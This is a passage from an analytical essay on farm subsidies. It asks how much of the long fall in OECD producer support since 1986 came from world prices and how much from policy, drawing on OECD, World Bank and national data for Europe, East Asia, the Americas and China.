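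Iceland's figures also show that a small change in a three-year average can reflect a larger change between single years. Its %PSE was no higher than 49% for 2022-24 in the 2025 survey and 52% for 2023-25 in the 2026 edition. Both periods include 2023 and 2024, so the change in the average is a third of the difference between 2022 and 2025. A three-point rise in the average would mean that support was about nine points higher in 2025 than in 2022, but the OECD may also have revised the data between editions.

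### China

China is the only country in the 2025 survey that has significantly raised its rate of support since the start of the century. Its %PSE rose from 5% in 2000-02 to 13% in 2022-24, and on the newest figures it is slightly above the OECD average.

Because China's farm sector is so large, this has changed where the world's farm support goes. The shares below, from the OECD, are of all positive support to producers in the 54 countries.

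| Provider | 2000-02 | 2022-24 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 7% | 44% |
| European Union | 30% | 16% |
| United States | 17% | 6% |
| Japan | 17% | 4% |

Much of the increase came from market price support, which approximately doubled in China in 2012. This is largely why consumers in the emerging economies, who paid close to world prices twenty years ago, now lose 4.1% of their spending on farm products to policy. The %PSE for emerging economies as a group rose from 3.8% to 6.7%. This net figure is low because India's implicit tax on its farmers offsets much of China's support. Positive support alone was 12.2% of receipts, nearly the OECD rate.

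China raised support while its economy was industrialising, as the rich countries did between the 1950s and the early 1980s. The Chinese increase is harder to attribute to farmers' influence, because China has no competitive national elections and no independent farm lobby of the European kind. Its leaders presumably had reasons of their own, such as food security or rural incomes. China's experience shows that support can grow quickly where farmers have few formal means of demanding it, which weakens the case for treating a high %PSE as evidence of farmers' political influence in any country.

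### The reported reversal since 2023

On 2 November 2026, the OECD reported that total support had risen from 17.6% of the value of production in 2023 to 19.1% in 2025, reversing the long decline. Support across the 56 countries now covered grew by $121 billion.

Most of that increase is a departure from trend. The two ratios imply that the value of production grew by about 6%, while support grew by nearly 15%. If support had only kept pace with production, it would have risen by some 45 billion dollars, about 75 billion less than it did. Libnanews' *Agricultural Support* (2026) gives an average of 885 billion dollars a year for 2023-25, which puts 2024 at around 875 billion. Support therefore rose in both years, but more in 2025 than in 2024.

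The 19.1% is not comparable with the OECD's 13%. It covers 18 more countries and measures total support, not just support to producers. It appears to count only positive support, like the 842 billion dollars in the previous edition, whereas the %PSE is a net figure. It also divides by the value of production instead of gross farm receipts. The choice of measure makes a large difference even for the same countries in the same years, here the 54 countries in 2022-24:

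| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Net producer support, as a share of gross farm receipts | about 9% |
| Positive producer support, as a share of gross farm receipts | 12.6% |
| Total positive support, as a share of the value of production | 18% |

The OECD's 2025 survey is inconsistent about positive support in 2022-24, which it puts at 14% of the value of production in the executive summary and 18% in the overview chapter. The higher figure fits the rest of the data. General services support of 112 billion dollars was 2.4% of production, so production was worth about 4.7 trillion dollars, and total support of 842 billion is 18% of that. The 14% may cover only support to producers. The executive summary also gives 27% for the start of the century, and comparing that with the new 19.1% would probably exaggerate the long decline.

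The decline was less continuous than the word "reversal" suggests. According to Ruíz Simón, the 2025 ratio of 19.1% is practically the level of 2008. It is also slightly below the OECD's 2010-19 average of 20% of production. The ratio for this wide group of countries seems to have moved sideways for about a decade, dropped in the early 2020s and then recovered part of the loss. However, 2008 is a somewhat low base for comparison, because world food prices spiked that year and high prices tend to depress the ratio.

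### Whether the rise reached the OECD countries

The persistence and lag interpretations both concern countries where farming is already a small part of the economy, so a rise in support in China would tell us little about either. In dollars, support rose in both emerging economies and OECD member countries. The OECD attributes the increase in emerging economies mostly to measures that raise prices, whereas the increase in its member countries was mainly budgetary.

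It is much less certain whether members' support also rose faster than their production. Their average %PSE was 13% in 2022-24 and slightly under 13% in 2023-25, but as in the Icelandic case, the two averages differ by only a third of the gap between 2022 and 2025. If the members' %PSE had been a full point higher in 2025 than in 2022, the average would have risen by only a third of a point, which rounding could easily hide. The comparison also starts from the wrong year, 2022, because the reported reversal began in 2023.

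The averages do limit how large a rise among the members could have been. Emerging economies account for 67% of production in the 56 countries and 58% of support, ABC Color reports. If either group had caused the whole 1.5-point rise alone, its ratio of support to production would have had to go up by a little over two points for the emerging economies, or about four and a half for the other countries. Most of the new money in OECD countries went to producers, so a jump of four and a half points should have shown up in the %PSE and lifted its three-year average by more than a point, unless support was unusually high in 2022. The average did not rise that much. Most of the rise relative to production therefore probably came from the emerging economies, perhaps with a small increase among the members.

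FarmingUK reports that the United Kingdom's %PSE stayed between about 12% and 14% from 2022 to 2025. This is consistent with a modest change across the OECD, but one country with its own new farm policy cannot represent the whole group. American disaster aid would affect the OECD average far more.

The rising cost to consumers also suggests that prices are the main channel. In the 2025 survey, farm policy cost consumers a net 144 billion dollars a year in 2022-24, or 3.2% of their spending at farm-gate prices. For 2023-25 the figure is 204 billion, or 4.4%. Egypt and Peru were added to the survey between the two estimates, but two countries are unlikely to account for a difference of 60 billion. Part of the increase may come from 2022 dropping out of the average. World food prices were exceptionally high that year, which narrowed the gap between domestic and world prices where governments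 hold domestic prices up and widened it where they hold them down. The cost to consumers could therefore have risen afterwards without any new policy.

A smaller share of support now comes with conditions. ABC Color reports that in 2023-25, 5.7% was tied to environmental measures and another 15% to compliance with regulations or similar standards, about 21% in all, down from 23% in 2022-24. This could mean that farmers are gaining influence, since they are paid more and asked for less, but growth in Asian price support could also lower the share, even if every European and American payment kept its conditions. Governments cannot attach conditions to a higher market price.

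## How much of the fall came from world prices and how much from policy

A rise in world prices can cut the %PSE by two-thirds without any change in policy. In the earlier worked example, wheat farmers sell 1,000 tonnes at a guaranteed price of 150 dollars a tonne and receive 10,000 dollars in payments. When the border price is 100 dollars, support makes up 37.5% of their receipts. If the border price rises to 140 dollars, the price gap shrinks from 50 dollars a tonne to 10, and the %PSE drops to 12.5%.

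The table compares this with two other policies that give the farmers the same support at the lower border price.

| Policy | Receipts, border price 100 | %PSE | Receipts, border price 140 | %PSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed price of 150, plus 10,000 in payments | 160,000 | 37.5% | 160,000 | 12.5% |
| Tariff of 50%, plus 10,000 in payments | 160,000 | 37.5% | 220,000 | 36.4% |
| No price support, 60,000 in payments | 160,000 | 37.5% | 200,000 | 30% |

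With a guaranteed price, the farmers receive 160,000 dollars whether or not the world price rises, but consumers and taxpayers contribute less of it when it does. With a tariff, the rise brings the farmers 60,000 dollars more and support grows from 60,000 to 80,000 dollars, yet the %PSE barely changes. The results for fixed payments are in between.

A 25-point fall therefore means different things depending on how a country supports prices. A country with guaranteed prices could get it from one year of high world prices. To reach 12.5% at the higher border price, a country with a tariff would have to cut it from 50% to about 7%. Import quotas work more like guaranteed prices, since a quota fixes the volume of imports and domestic supply and demand set the domestic price.

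### The rebound of 1998

World prices fell sharply in 1998, after growers had planted more in response to the high prices of the mid-1990s and the Asian financial crisis had weakened demand. Forecasters expected wheat in the 1998/99 season to sell for a third less than two years earlier. The OECD average %PSE rose from 32% to 37% in one year, and the OECD (1999) attributed this largely to a fall in world prices that domestic prices did not follow. If most support had come from tariffs set as a percentage of the import price, domestic prices would have fallen too and the %PSE would have stayed about the same, so much of the support in the late 1990s must still have worked like a price guarantee.

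Some of the rise came from new policy decisions. Several governments raised tariffs or used export subsidies more, and the United States paid emergency aid to crop farmers. But producer support across the OECD grew by 28 billion dollars while the net cost of farm policy to consumers grew by 21 billion, so most of the increase probably came through prices.

National agencies expected net farm income to fall that year by 16% in the United States, 21% in Australia and 4% in the European Union. The opposite happened ten years later, when farm revenues reached a record and the %PSE fell to 21%. In the short run, the %PSE tends to rise when farmers are in trouble and fall when they prosper, so a change over a year or two is a poor guide to their political success.

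The rebound also showed how much of the earlier decline depended on market prices. According to the figures the OECD published at the time, the %PSE had fallen from 41% in 1986-88 to 32% in 1997, and one year of low prices reversed more than half of that fall.

### Starting the series in a trough

World prices were low in 1986-88, the OECD's usual baseline for measuring progress. A low border price widens the price gap, making the starting level of support look unusually high. Suppose 100 dollars was a depressed price for wheat and 120 was normal. At 120, the farmers with the guaranteed price would have had a %PSE of 25%. Half of the fall from 37.5% to 12.5% would then come from prices returning to normal, an effect that would appear in any series starting in a slump.

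According to the OECD, market price support fell over the first decade largely because world prices trended upward, and to a lesser extent because supported prices fell. Export subsidies had helped to depress world prices in the 1980s, so some of the later rise in prices may have come from reform, but the OECD's estimates do not separate that effect.

The choice of end year matters almost as much. The OECD (2009) put the average %PSE at 37% in 1986-88 and 30% in 1996-98, a fall of seven points. The second period begins in 1996, when farm incomes in most OECD countries were at or near historical peaks. A comparison ending in the slump of the late 1990s gives a much smaller fall.

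### Support in real terms

Butault (2011) made that comparison in *Evolution of Agricultural Support in Real Terms in OECD Countries*. He adjusted the OECD's money figures for general inflation using the GDP deflator, a price index for the whole economy. He also calculated purchasing power parities for farm products, which are conversion rates based on what the same products cost in different countries. These allowed him to add up output across countries and separate changes in volume from changes in price.

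Support to producers in the OECD area fell by 20% in real terms before 1999, but the %PSE fell by only two points because farm receipts also fell as world prices declined. Between 1999 and 2009, world prices and receipts rose, both measures of support fell faster, and the gap between domestic and border prices narrowed considerably.

These results imply more reform before 1999 than the two-point fall in the %PSE suggests. If the %PSE went from 37% to 35% while real support fell by a fifth, real receipts must have fallen by about 15% and the real value of output at border prices by about 13%. Had governments kept real receipts at their 1986 level, the %PSE would have risen to about 45%. Instead, they let farmers bear the loss from lower prices and also reduced support. Against that benchmark of constant real receipts, policy lowered the %PSE by about ten points, and falling world prices raised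 it by about eight.

Butault describes world prices as falling before 1999, whereas the OECD's survey of that year describes an upward trend. Both can be right, because the OECD compared three-year averages in current money, and prices can rise in current money while falling behind inflation. Butault's period also runs further into the slump.

Whether prices are measured in current or real terms affects how much of the fall is attributed to policy. If a government leaves a guaranteed price at 150 dollars for ten years and inflation is 3% a year, the guarantee loses about a quarter of its real value without a vote. The guarantee hasn't changed in current money, so any narrowing of the gap between it and the world price appears to come from the world price. But the government has cut the guarantee in real terms. A farm lobby at full strength would presumably have obtained an annual increase,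 so it makes sense for a study of influence to count this erosion as policy.

Butault's method corrects for inflation, which shows what happened to the purchasing power of support but does not separate the effect of a reform from that of a higher border price. His second period starts in a slump and ends just after the price spike of 2007-08, so world prices were bound to contribute to the fall. An average for the OECD area can also hide opposite movements, since governments in some countries may have cut guarantees while others only benefited from the market.

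### From the slump to the record low of 2011

The OECD's 2009 figures make it possible to split the %PSE into market price support and budgetary payments.

| Share of gross farm receipts | 1986-88 | 2006-08 |
|---|---|---|
| Market price support | 28.5% | 11.3% |
| Budgetary payments | 8.5% | 11.9% |
| %PSE | 37.1% | 23.1% |

Market price support fell by 17 points and payments rose by 3, so lower price support accounts for more than the whole decline. But changes in world prices can also change price support. If all of it had worked like a guaranteed price fixed in current money, higher world prices could explain the entire fall, and the only effect of policy would have been to add three points in payments. If it had all worked like a percentage tariff, policy would explain both changes. The average price farmers received was 50% above the border price in 1986-88 and 16% above it in 2006-08,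 which is consistent with either explanation.

Year-to-year changes are easier to explain. The OECD splits each annual change in producer support into contributions from price support and payments by changing each component while holding the others constant. In 2008 American support fell by 31.5%. Lower price support alone would have reduced it by 34%, but slightly higher payments offset a little of that. In South Korea support fell by 16%, mainly because the world price of rice rose steeply. Domestic decisions were the main cause of the change in price support only in Turkey, where state marketing boards raised their purchase prices and support grew by 38%. For the OECD as a whole, a further breakdown identified border prices in dollars as the main driver, while exchange rates strengthened the effect in some countries and weakened it in others.

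Between 2006 and 2008 the average %PSE fell from 26% to 21%. Producer support in dollars rose by 3%, but the value of farm production rose by 29%. Support specific to milk fell from over 40% of milk receipts in 2003-05 to 13% in 2006-08, and the OECD attributes the large drop in price support to the rise in world dairy prices.

The OECD also attributed the record low of 2011, when the %PSE stood at 19%, to world markets. Dawn, in a news agency report from September 2012, quotes it as saying that the decline was "driven by developments on international markets, rather than by explicit policy changes". The summary by TABLE (2012), a food policy platform, applies the remark to many countries rather than all, and adds that no major policy changes took effect in 2011. The exact level is uncertain because the OECD revises its estimates. WATTAgNet, a trade publication, reported 18% for 2010, also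 as a record low, but a year later the OECD's figure for 2010 was 20%. That revision is as large as the whole fall in the %PSE that Butault found before 1999.

Governments changed their policies in these years. Decoupled payments grew from $2 billion a year in 1986-88 to $57 billion in 2006-08, mostly because the European Union introduced its Single Payment Scheme. Changes in world prices could not have created those payments. Swiss farmers received nearly five times the world price in 1986-88 and 1.83 times the world price in 2006-08, and a change that large is hard to attribute to the market alone.

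But reform of this kind often replaced one transfer with another. Ball (2010), in *The Economic Impact of Public Support to Agriculture*, notes that European farmers could respond to high market prices and still collect a fixed annual payment. The case that support persisted is therefore stronger than the fall in their %PSE would suggest.

The most pessimistic assessment from this period is *Long Term Trends in Agricultural Policy Impacts* (2011), OECD economist Roger Martini's study of reform in six OECD regions. He concludes that every region made progress, though unevenly, and that reform works best when it reduces market price support, while replacing one land-based payment with another achieves relatively little. He attributes much of the recent progress to market developments rather than changes in the underlying policies, so the reductions in price support could reverse if commodity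 prices stopped rising.

### What happened when prices fell again

By 2018-20 world food prices in dollars were about a quarter below their 2011 level. If support had still responded to prices as it did in 1998, the %PSE should have risen by several points. Instead, the OECD puts it at 18.2% in 2018-20, almost the same as in 2010-12. It then fell to 13% in 2022-24, after another surge in world prices.

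Average support fell when prices rose and, at least in the 2010s, did not recover when prices fell. This counts against the simplest version of the price reading, in which support returns automatically. It is also some evidence for the lag reading, in which governments let farmers take most of the loss in a slump.

But the test was milder than the dollar prices suggest. The OECD's conversions imply that a euro was worth about 1.38 dollars in 2011 and 1.14 in 2018-20. In euros, world prices fell by only about a tenth, so there was less upward pressure on European price support. Decoupled payments also don't rise when prices fall, and by then Europe relied on them heavily. That reliance was a result of reform, though, because governments had moved farmers out of programmes that compensate for low prices and into ones that pay the same amount regardless.

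### Support per farmer and as a share of the economy

Gross farm receipts are an awkward denominator for studying influence because they grow when world prices rise. Dividing support by the number of farm workers or by GDP avoids this problem, but world prices still affect support itself. American support fell from about 34 billion dollars in 2007 to 23 billion in 2008, so support per farmer must have fallen by nearly a third, mostly because of the market.

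The change in support per worker depends heavily on how fast people leave farming. The figures below come from the OECD's 1999 survey, and the later year is 1996 or 1997.

| Country or group | Agriculture's share of employment | Agriculture's share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 7.5% in 1986-88, 5.0% later | 3.1% in 1986-88, 1.9% later |
| Japan | 8.2% in 1986-88, 5.3% later | 2.8% in 1986-88, 1.9% later |
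| United States | 2.9% in 1986-88, 2.7% later | 1.9% in 1986-88, 1.7% later |

In the European Union and Japan, agriculture's share of employment fell by about a third within a decade, so real support had to fall by nearly a third before support per remaining farm worker declined. Across the OECD, real support fell by 20%. If it fell at that rate in the European Union and Japan, support per farm worker rose by up to 20% in the European Union and somewhat more in Japan. The gains were probably smaller than this because total employment was growing. In the United States, farming's share of employment hardly changed, so support per worker fell by at least 14% under the same assumption.

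For Europe and Japan, this measure favours the persistence reading. The farmers who remained may have received at least as much each, after inflation, as farmers had a decade earlier. But a shrinking group can get more per head simply because the total is slow to adjust, which is what the lag reading predicts for the early part of a decline. Support per full-time farmer also varied widely between countries in 1996-98, from about 500 dollars in Mexico to 34,000 in Switzerland. Ball's book includes an estimate that in the United States in 2005 farmers kept only about 50 cents of each dollar the government spent on farm subsidies, while landowners got 25, consumers got 20, and 5 were wasted.

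Total support as a share of GDP gives the opposite impression. On the OECD's 2009 figures, it fell by almost two-thirds, from 2.5% in 1986-88 to 0.9% in 2006-08, while the %PSE fell by well under half. But support would have fallen relative to GDP anyway as farming's share of the economy shrank, so the larger drop is weaker evidence for the lag reading than it looks.

Dividing total support as a share of GDP by farming's share of GDP removes that effect, because it gives total support per dollar of value added in farming. On the 1999 figures, total support across the OECD was 2.1% of GDP in 1986-88 and farming was 2.8%, so support came to 75 cents per dollar of value added. A decade later the shares were 1.3% and 2.1%, and support came to 62 cents. If it had stayed at 75 cents, total support would still have fallen to about 1.6% of GDP. Farming's smaller share of GDP therefore explains about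 0.5 points of the 0.8-point fall, and lower support per dollar of value added explains the other 0.3.

Like the %PSE, this ratio compares support with the size of farming, so the two usually move together. The ratio fell by about a sixth, so support declined faster than the sector did. This mildly favours the lag reading, although the price reading could account for much of the fall, since the second period includes the high prices of 1996.

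The three measures diverge most clearly in South Korea. Between 1986-88 and 1996-98, total support fell from 9% of GDP to about 5%, and support per dollar of farm value added fell from about 87 cents to 79 cents. But because agriculture's share of employment halved, from 22% to 11%, total support per farm worker rose from 41% to 45% of national output per worker, even as the economy grew fast.

In the United States, by contrast, most of the decline in farming's weight came before 1986, so it can explain hardly any of the fall in support over the following decade. Either farmers' influence fell long after farming's weight did, as in the lag reading, or world prices caused most of the fall in support.

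### How much credit policy deserves

The OECD average %PSE fell 24 percentage points, from 37% in 1986-88 to 13% in 2022-24. None of the OECD's studies divides the whole fall between policy and world prices, but the evidence above allows a rough range for the split.

Comparing years with similar world prices gives a low estimate of policy's share. Prices were low in both 1986 and 1999, and the %PSE fell by 2 points between them. In dollars, prices were about as high in 2022-24 as in 2011, and the %PSE fell by 6 points between those periods. Higher world prices do not obviously explain these 8 points, a third of the total fall. The other 16 points came between 1999 and 2011, when prices rose from a trough to a peak, and this estimate counts all of them as the effect of prices. That probably understates policy's share, since Europe carried out its largest reforms in those years. But the dollar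 strengthened after 2011, so prices in euros and yen were higher in 2022-24 than in 2011, and a few of the 8 points may also be due to higher prices.

To get a high estimate of policy's share, we can subtract only the part of the fall that the OECD attributes mainly to markets. The %PSE fell from 26% in 2006 to 19% in 2011, and the OECD attributes the lows of 2007, 2008 and 2011 mainly to world prices. Subtracting those 7 points leaves 17, or about 70% of the total fall. This estimate is probably too high, because world prices were also recovering in the early 2000s and rose steeply again after 2020.

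Policy accounts for somewhere between a third and 70% of the decline, and about half is a reasonable guess. The OECD revises its estimates by a point or two from one edition to the next, so a more precise figure isn't justified. The range counts it as policy when a government lets inflation erode a guarantee or a payment. If only deliberate cuts count, policy's share is lower, perhaps well below a third.

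Even the low estimate amounts to a real loss for farmers, since taking eight points off a %PSE of 37% reduces the mark-up over border prices from 59% to 41%. World prices therefore don't explain the whole fall, but they explain enough of it that the drop from 37% to 13% is not a reliable measure of how much influence farmers lost.

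## Longer historical series and comparisons between countries

The OECD's estimates begin in 1986, after most farmers in rich countries had already left the land. A World Bank project led by the economist Kym Anderson estimated support during the years when they were leaving, by comparing domestic and border prices for each year from 1955. *Five Decades of Distortions to Agricultural Incentives* (Anderson 2009) presents results for 75 countries with 92% of the world's population, and an update extended the work to 82 countries and to 2010.

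### The nominal rate of assistance

The project's main measure is the nominal rate of assistance (NRA), the percentage by which policy raises farmers' gross returns above what they would be without it. The NRA equals the OECD's nominal assistance coefficient minus one, so a %PSE of 37.5% corresponds to an NRA of 60%, and the recent %PSE of 13% corresponds to an NRA of about 15%. Unlike the %PSE, the NRA can exceed 100%.

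The conversion is approximate because the two projects count support somewhat differently. The World Bank researchers estimated price gaps for products that make up about 70% of farm output and made what Anderson and colleagues call a "guesstimate" for the rest. They also left decoupled payments out of the main rate, reasoning that they should not affect what farmers produce. That makes sense in a study of trade, but a decoupled payment is still a financial gain for the farm lobby that secures it. The national NRAs below include these payments unless the text says otherwise.

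The project also estimated how much policy helped producers of other traded goods, mainly manufacturers. This gives a relative rate of assistance:

relative rate = (1 + farm NRA) ÷ (1 + NRA for other traded goods) − 1

In Britain in 1958, policy raised farmers' returns by 80% and those of other producers by 17%, according to Valenzuela, Croser and colleagues (2008) in *Annual Estimates of Distortions to Agricultural Incentives in High-Income Countries*. The relative rate, which compares the two, was 53%. A negative relative rate means policy favours industry over farming, even if farmers receive some support. The rate was negative in Australia and New Zealand for most of the twentieth century because their tariffs on manufactures were far higher than their farm support.

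### Before 1955

Records for earlier periods are mostly histories of tariffs, not annual rates of support. England taxed and licensed grain exports from the late 1100s to the 1660s to keep food cheap. It then began protecting its grain growers, and British protection was strongest under the Corn Laws of 1815. Parliament repealed these laws in the 1840s. Protection returned in the 1930s, when farming was a much smaller part of the British economy than at the time of repeal.

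Elsewhere in Europe, cheap American grain arrived in the 1870s and 1880s. French and German farmers obtained tariffs against it, while Danish farmers used it to feed livestock. Japan became a regular importer of rice around 1900. Manufacturers wanted cheap rice because its price largely determined what their workers' wages could buy, but farmers wanted protection, and the government imposed a tariff in 1904. During the First World War the domestic price was more than 30% above the import price. After riots over high food prices just after the war, the government kept the protection and extended it to Japan's colonies.

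Anderson sees a general pattern in this history, in which poor agrarian countries tax their farmers and then gradually move to supporting them as they industrialise. Britain fits this pattern only loosely. Its farmers lost their protection early in the country's industrial history and had little for most of a century, so their later support can hardly have been left over from when they were numerous.

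### The rise to the 1980s

Annual rates, available from 1955, show the change in more detail. Anderson and colleagues give averages for high-income countries in selected years, counting each country equally and excluding decoupled payments.

| Year | Average NRA, high-income countries |
|---|---|
| 1972 | 46% |
| 1974 | 26% |
| 1976 | 61% |
| 1984 | 77% |
| 1987 | 137% |
| 2005 | 41% |
| 2009 | 19% |

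The OECD series thus starts almost exactly at the peak, which low world prices had raised. An NRA of 137% corresponds to 58% of receipts, well above the OECD's average of 37% for 1986-88. Much of the difference must come from the weighting, since a simple average gives Iceland the same weight as the United States.

Support was only slightly lower in 2005 than in 1972. The comparison probably overstates even this small fall, because the 2005 average excludes decoupled payments, which were large by then, and includes formerly communist countries, most of which supported their farmers less than Western Europe did. Rising world prices then reduced the average further by 2009. Part of the apparent long decline in the OECD series since 1987 is therefore a return from an exceptional peak to the level of the early 1970s.

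Individual countries followed different paths to the peak. The averages below come from the annual tables in Valenzuela and colleagues.

| Average NRA | 1956-60 | 1968-72 | 1983-87 | 2003-07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 53% | 91% | 101% | 44% |
| United Kingdom | 63% | 32% | 106% | 48% |

German farm support jumped from 65% in 1961 to 113% in 1962, the year the European Community created its Common Agricultural Policy. Some of the jump may be an artifact of the data, since the estimate for sheepmeat went from 11% to 279% in a single year. After that, the rate stayed near 100% for much of the next quarter-century, apart from a sharp dip when world food prices spiked in the mid-1970s.

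British support fell from 80% in 1958 to 27% in 1970, contrary to Anderson's account of a steady increase from the 1930s to the 1980s. It rose again after Britain joined the European Community in 1973, and reached 125% in 1986. The British government had accepted the existing members' generous farm support as part of a much larger bargain, so the rise surely does not mean that British farmers had become several times more influential at home. The change was also less abrupt than the data suggest, because Valenzuela and colleagues assume that every member has the same rate for each product from the year it joins.

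The rise was steepest in East Asia. The figures below are relative rates from Anderson and colleagues, averaged over each decade.

| Relative rate | 1960s | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | −13% | 42% | 126% | 180% | 148% |
| Taiwan | −4% | 3% | 20% | 47% | 63% |

South Korean farming's share of employment halved between 1986-88 and the late 1990s, while the relative rate was climbing to its highest level. In Japan, the NRA for beef rose from −5% in 1955 to 167% in 1969, and the NRA for milk rose from 49% to 199% in 1968. In *Distortions to Agricultural Incentives in Japan, Korea, and Taiwan*, Honma and Hayami find the figures consistent with the hypothesis that fast industrialisation made farming less competitive and left farmers' incomes behind those of other workers. They explain support by farmers' need for it and governments' willingness to provide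 it, which does not require farmers to have been politically strong.

### Estimating the lag

If farmers' influence follows their economic weight after a delay, one way to get a rough estimate of the delay is to compare the year when farming fell below 10% of employment with the years when farm support peaked and when it fell to half its peak.

The first of these dates is the hardest to establish, because Valenzuela and colleagues give no employment figures. According to the OECD's 1999 survey, farming made up 7.5% of employment in the European Union in 1986-88. That average included Spain, Portugal and Greece, so the share in Germany and the United Kingdom had almost certainly fallen below 10% by then. In South Korea, it was still 11% in 1996 or 1997.

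| Country | Farming below 10% of employment | Peak rate | First year below half the peak | Start of lasting fall below half (to 2007) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | before 1986-88 | 118% in 1983 | 1989 | 2004 |
| United Kingdom | before 1986-88 | 125% in 1986 | 1989 | 2004 |
| Switzerland | no figure | 440% in 1988 | 1995 | 2004 |
| Iceland | no figure | 435% in 1985 | 1993 | 2000 |
| South Korea | after 1996 | 180% in the 1990s | 148% in the 2000s | 148% in the 2000s |

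The Korean figures are decade averages of the relative rate, and the others are annual NRAs. The German and United Kingdom series share the same product rates from 1973 and differ only in what each country's farms produced, so they are not independent cases. The Swiss series is informative only from 1979, because each product has the same rate in every earlier year, presumably filled in from later data.

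Support peaked between 1983 and 1988 in all four European countries. If it had followed the decline of farming by a fixed delay, the peaks would have been spread out, because these countries industrialised at different times. Britain industrialised first, and its farm workforce was already small when Germany's was still large. Something that affected all four countries at once, such as the low world prices of the mid-1980s, explains the timing better than the decline of farming in each country does. South Korea fits a fixed delay even less well, because its support peaked before farming fell below 10% of employment, or at about the same time.

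The length of the delay also depends on the threshold chosen for farming's share of employment. In the United States, that share fell from 12.2% in 1950 to 4% in 1970, crossing 10% between those years. If American support peaked in 1987, as the average for rich countries did, the delay was between 17 and 37 years. With a threshold of 20%, which the United States crossed between 1930 and 1945, it was between 42 and 57 years. With a threshold of 3% there was no delay, because farming's share was 2.9% in 1986-88. The lag reading gives no basis for choosing among these thresholds, so the delay of about forty years that the American figures seemed to suggest is only one of many possible estimates.

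The time from the peak to a lasting fall below half is easier to measure, and was 15 to 21 years in the four European countries. If decoupled payments are left out, the lasting fall begins in 2000 in Germany and Switzerland and in 1994 in the United Kingdom. The United Kingdom's date is ten years earlier than when the payments are included, which shows how far they replaced price support there.

Support took longer to fall to half its peak when measured as a share of receipts than when measured by the NRA. Germany's peak NRA of 118% equals 54% of receipts, and half of that is 27%, or an NRA of 37%. German support fell to that level in 2005, and British support fell below half its own peak share in 2007. Swiss and Icelandic support had not halved by 2007, when the series ends. Icelandic support still has not halved in the OECD's newest figures, having fallen from about 81% of receipts at its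 peak to 52% today.

The OECD's later estimates suggest that support did not recover after the high world prices of 2007, at least in the European Union, where support of 17.4% of receipts is equivalent to an NRA of about 21%. The table therefore supports part of the lag reading, because European farmers lost a large part of their support within about two decades of the peak. It does not support the claim that the decline of farming determined when this happened.

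### Farming's share of the economy and support

Comparing countries is another way to look for a link between farming's economic weight and its political influence. In the late 1990s, agriculture made up 1.9% of GDP in both the European Union and Japan and 1.7% in the United States. In 2023-25, the %PSE was 17.4% in the European Union, more than 35% in Japan and 8% in the United States. Farming's share of GDP has changed since the 1990s, but probably not by enough to explain why the share of farm receipts that comes from policy is more than four times as large in Japan as in the United States.

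Across a wider set of countries, farm support has no simple link to farming's share of the economy either. India, Viet Nam and Argentina tax their farmers on balance, although farming is a larger part of their economies than in most OECD countries. Switzerland, Norway and Iceland have small farm sectors and support them heavily. Australia and New Zealand, which export much of what their farms produce, give almost no support.

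Anderson and colleagues find that relative rates of assistance tend to be lower where a country has a stronger comparative advantage in farming, measured by net farm exports as a share of total farm trade. Part of the reason is that a tariff on imported food raises revenue, whereas a government must pay a subsidy to raise the price of an export. Farmers who compete well abroad also earn more from the market and have less to gain from lobbying. New Zealand's low %PSE does not show that its farmers lack influence, because they may have used that influence to get cheaper imports or better access to foreign markets.

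Argentina and Brazil are both large farm exporters, and each country's annual soybean exports grew from about 4 billion dollars in 2000 to about 17 billion in 2008. Over this period, Argentina raised its export taxes, while Brazilian farmers became net recipients of subsidies. Richardson (2012), in *The Politics of Abundance*, attributes the difference to how well farmers had organised.

Argentine farmers could rent land for a season and hire machinery, so they had less money tied up in their farms and could manage risk through markets. Over several decades they let their once powerful associations weaken and withdrew from electoral politics. When the government raised export taxes again in 2008, they blocked highways for four months, but the taxes stayed historically high. In Brazil, government policies had badly weakened the land rental market, and large landowners came to dominate production.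 About 5,000 soybean farmers in the state of Mato Grosso supplied 7% of the soybeans traded worldwide. They had more capital at risk than Argentine farmers and fewer ways to spread that risk, so they funded associations, took over parties at state level and got farmers elected.

The two countries also differed in other ways, including their governments, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of organisation. Still, Argentine farming was booming when farmers failed to stop the tax, so a group's economic weight can grow while its political influence is low. It is at least possible that a group's economic weight can also shrink while its influence is high.

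These comparisons show that farming's current share of the economy predicts support poorly. They don't directly test the lag reading, which concerns how support changes within a country. Japan, for example, could rank above the United States today because its farm sector shrank later.

### Why a smaller farm sector can get more support

Economists argue that support rose as farming shrank because having fewer farmers made each one cheaper for everyone else to support. This explanation doesn't depend on farmers keeping the strength they once had.

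Suppose an economy has 100 workers and the government wants to give each farmer 1,000 dollars. If 50 of the workers are farmers, each of the other 50 pays 1,000 dollars. If only 5 are farmers, each of the other 95 pays about 53 dollars. Farmers then have 90% fewer votes, but the cost to each of the other voters is about 95% lower. De Gorter, Nielson and Rausser (1992) and Swinnen (1994), whose models Anderson and colleagues review, show that under plausible assumptions the lower cost has a larger effect than the lost votes.

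Rising incomes also weaken opposition to higher food prices. Workers in a poor country spend much of their income on food, so higher prices hurt them badly and put employers under pressure to raise wages. Both effects are smaller in a rich country, where food takes a smaller share of the household budget.

Decline can also make lobbying more worthwhile. When the government supports a growing industry, new firms enter and compete away the gain, but few enter a declining industry, so its existing producers keep more of what they win. Better roads and communications also make it easier for farmers to organise, although Anderson and colleagues report some dispute about this. Even rich countries have many farmers, whose interests often conflict, so organising them is still difficult.

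On this account, support was high in the 1980s partly because there were few farmers. That differs from the persistence reading and is the reverse of the lag reading. The account fits South Korea and Taiwan well. It fits Britain between 1958 and 1970 less well, and it does not obviously explain why support would fall anywhere after the 1980s.

However, the cost argument may weaken as farming becomes very small. In the example, going from 50 farmers to 5 saves each of the other workers 947 dollars, while going from 5 to 2 saves them only about 32 dollars more. Few voters will notice that extra saving, but farmers continue to lose votes. This could explain why support levelled off, though probably not why it fell by half.

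### What the regressions find

Anderson and colleagues use a set of regressions to estimate how a country's relative rate of assistance in a given year between 1955 and 2007 varies with income per head, its square, and arable land per head, taken together. Arable land per head serves as a measure of comparative advantage in farming.

| Sample | Observations | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
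| Asia | 405 | 72% |
| Africa | 619 | 7% |
| Latin America | 295 | 33% |
| High-income countries | 872 | 42% |
| All countries | 2,336 | 59% |

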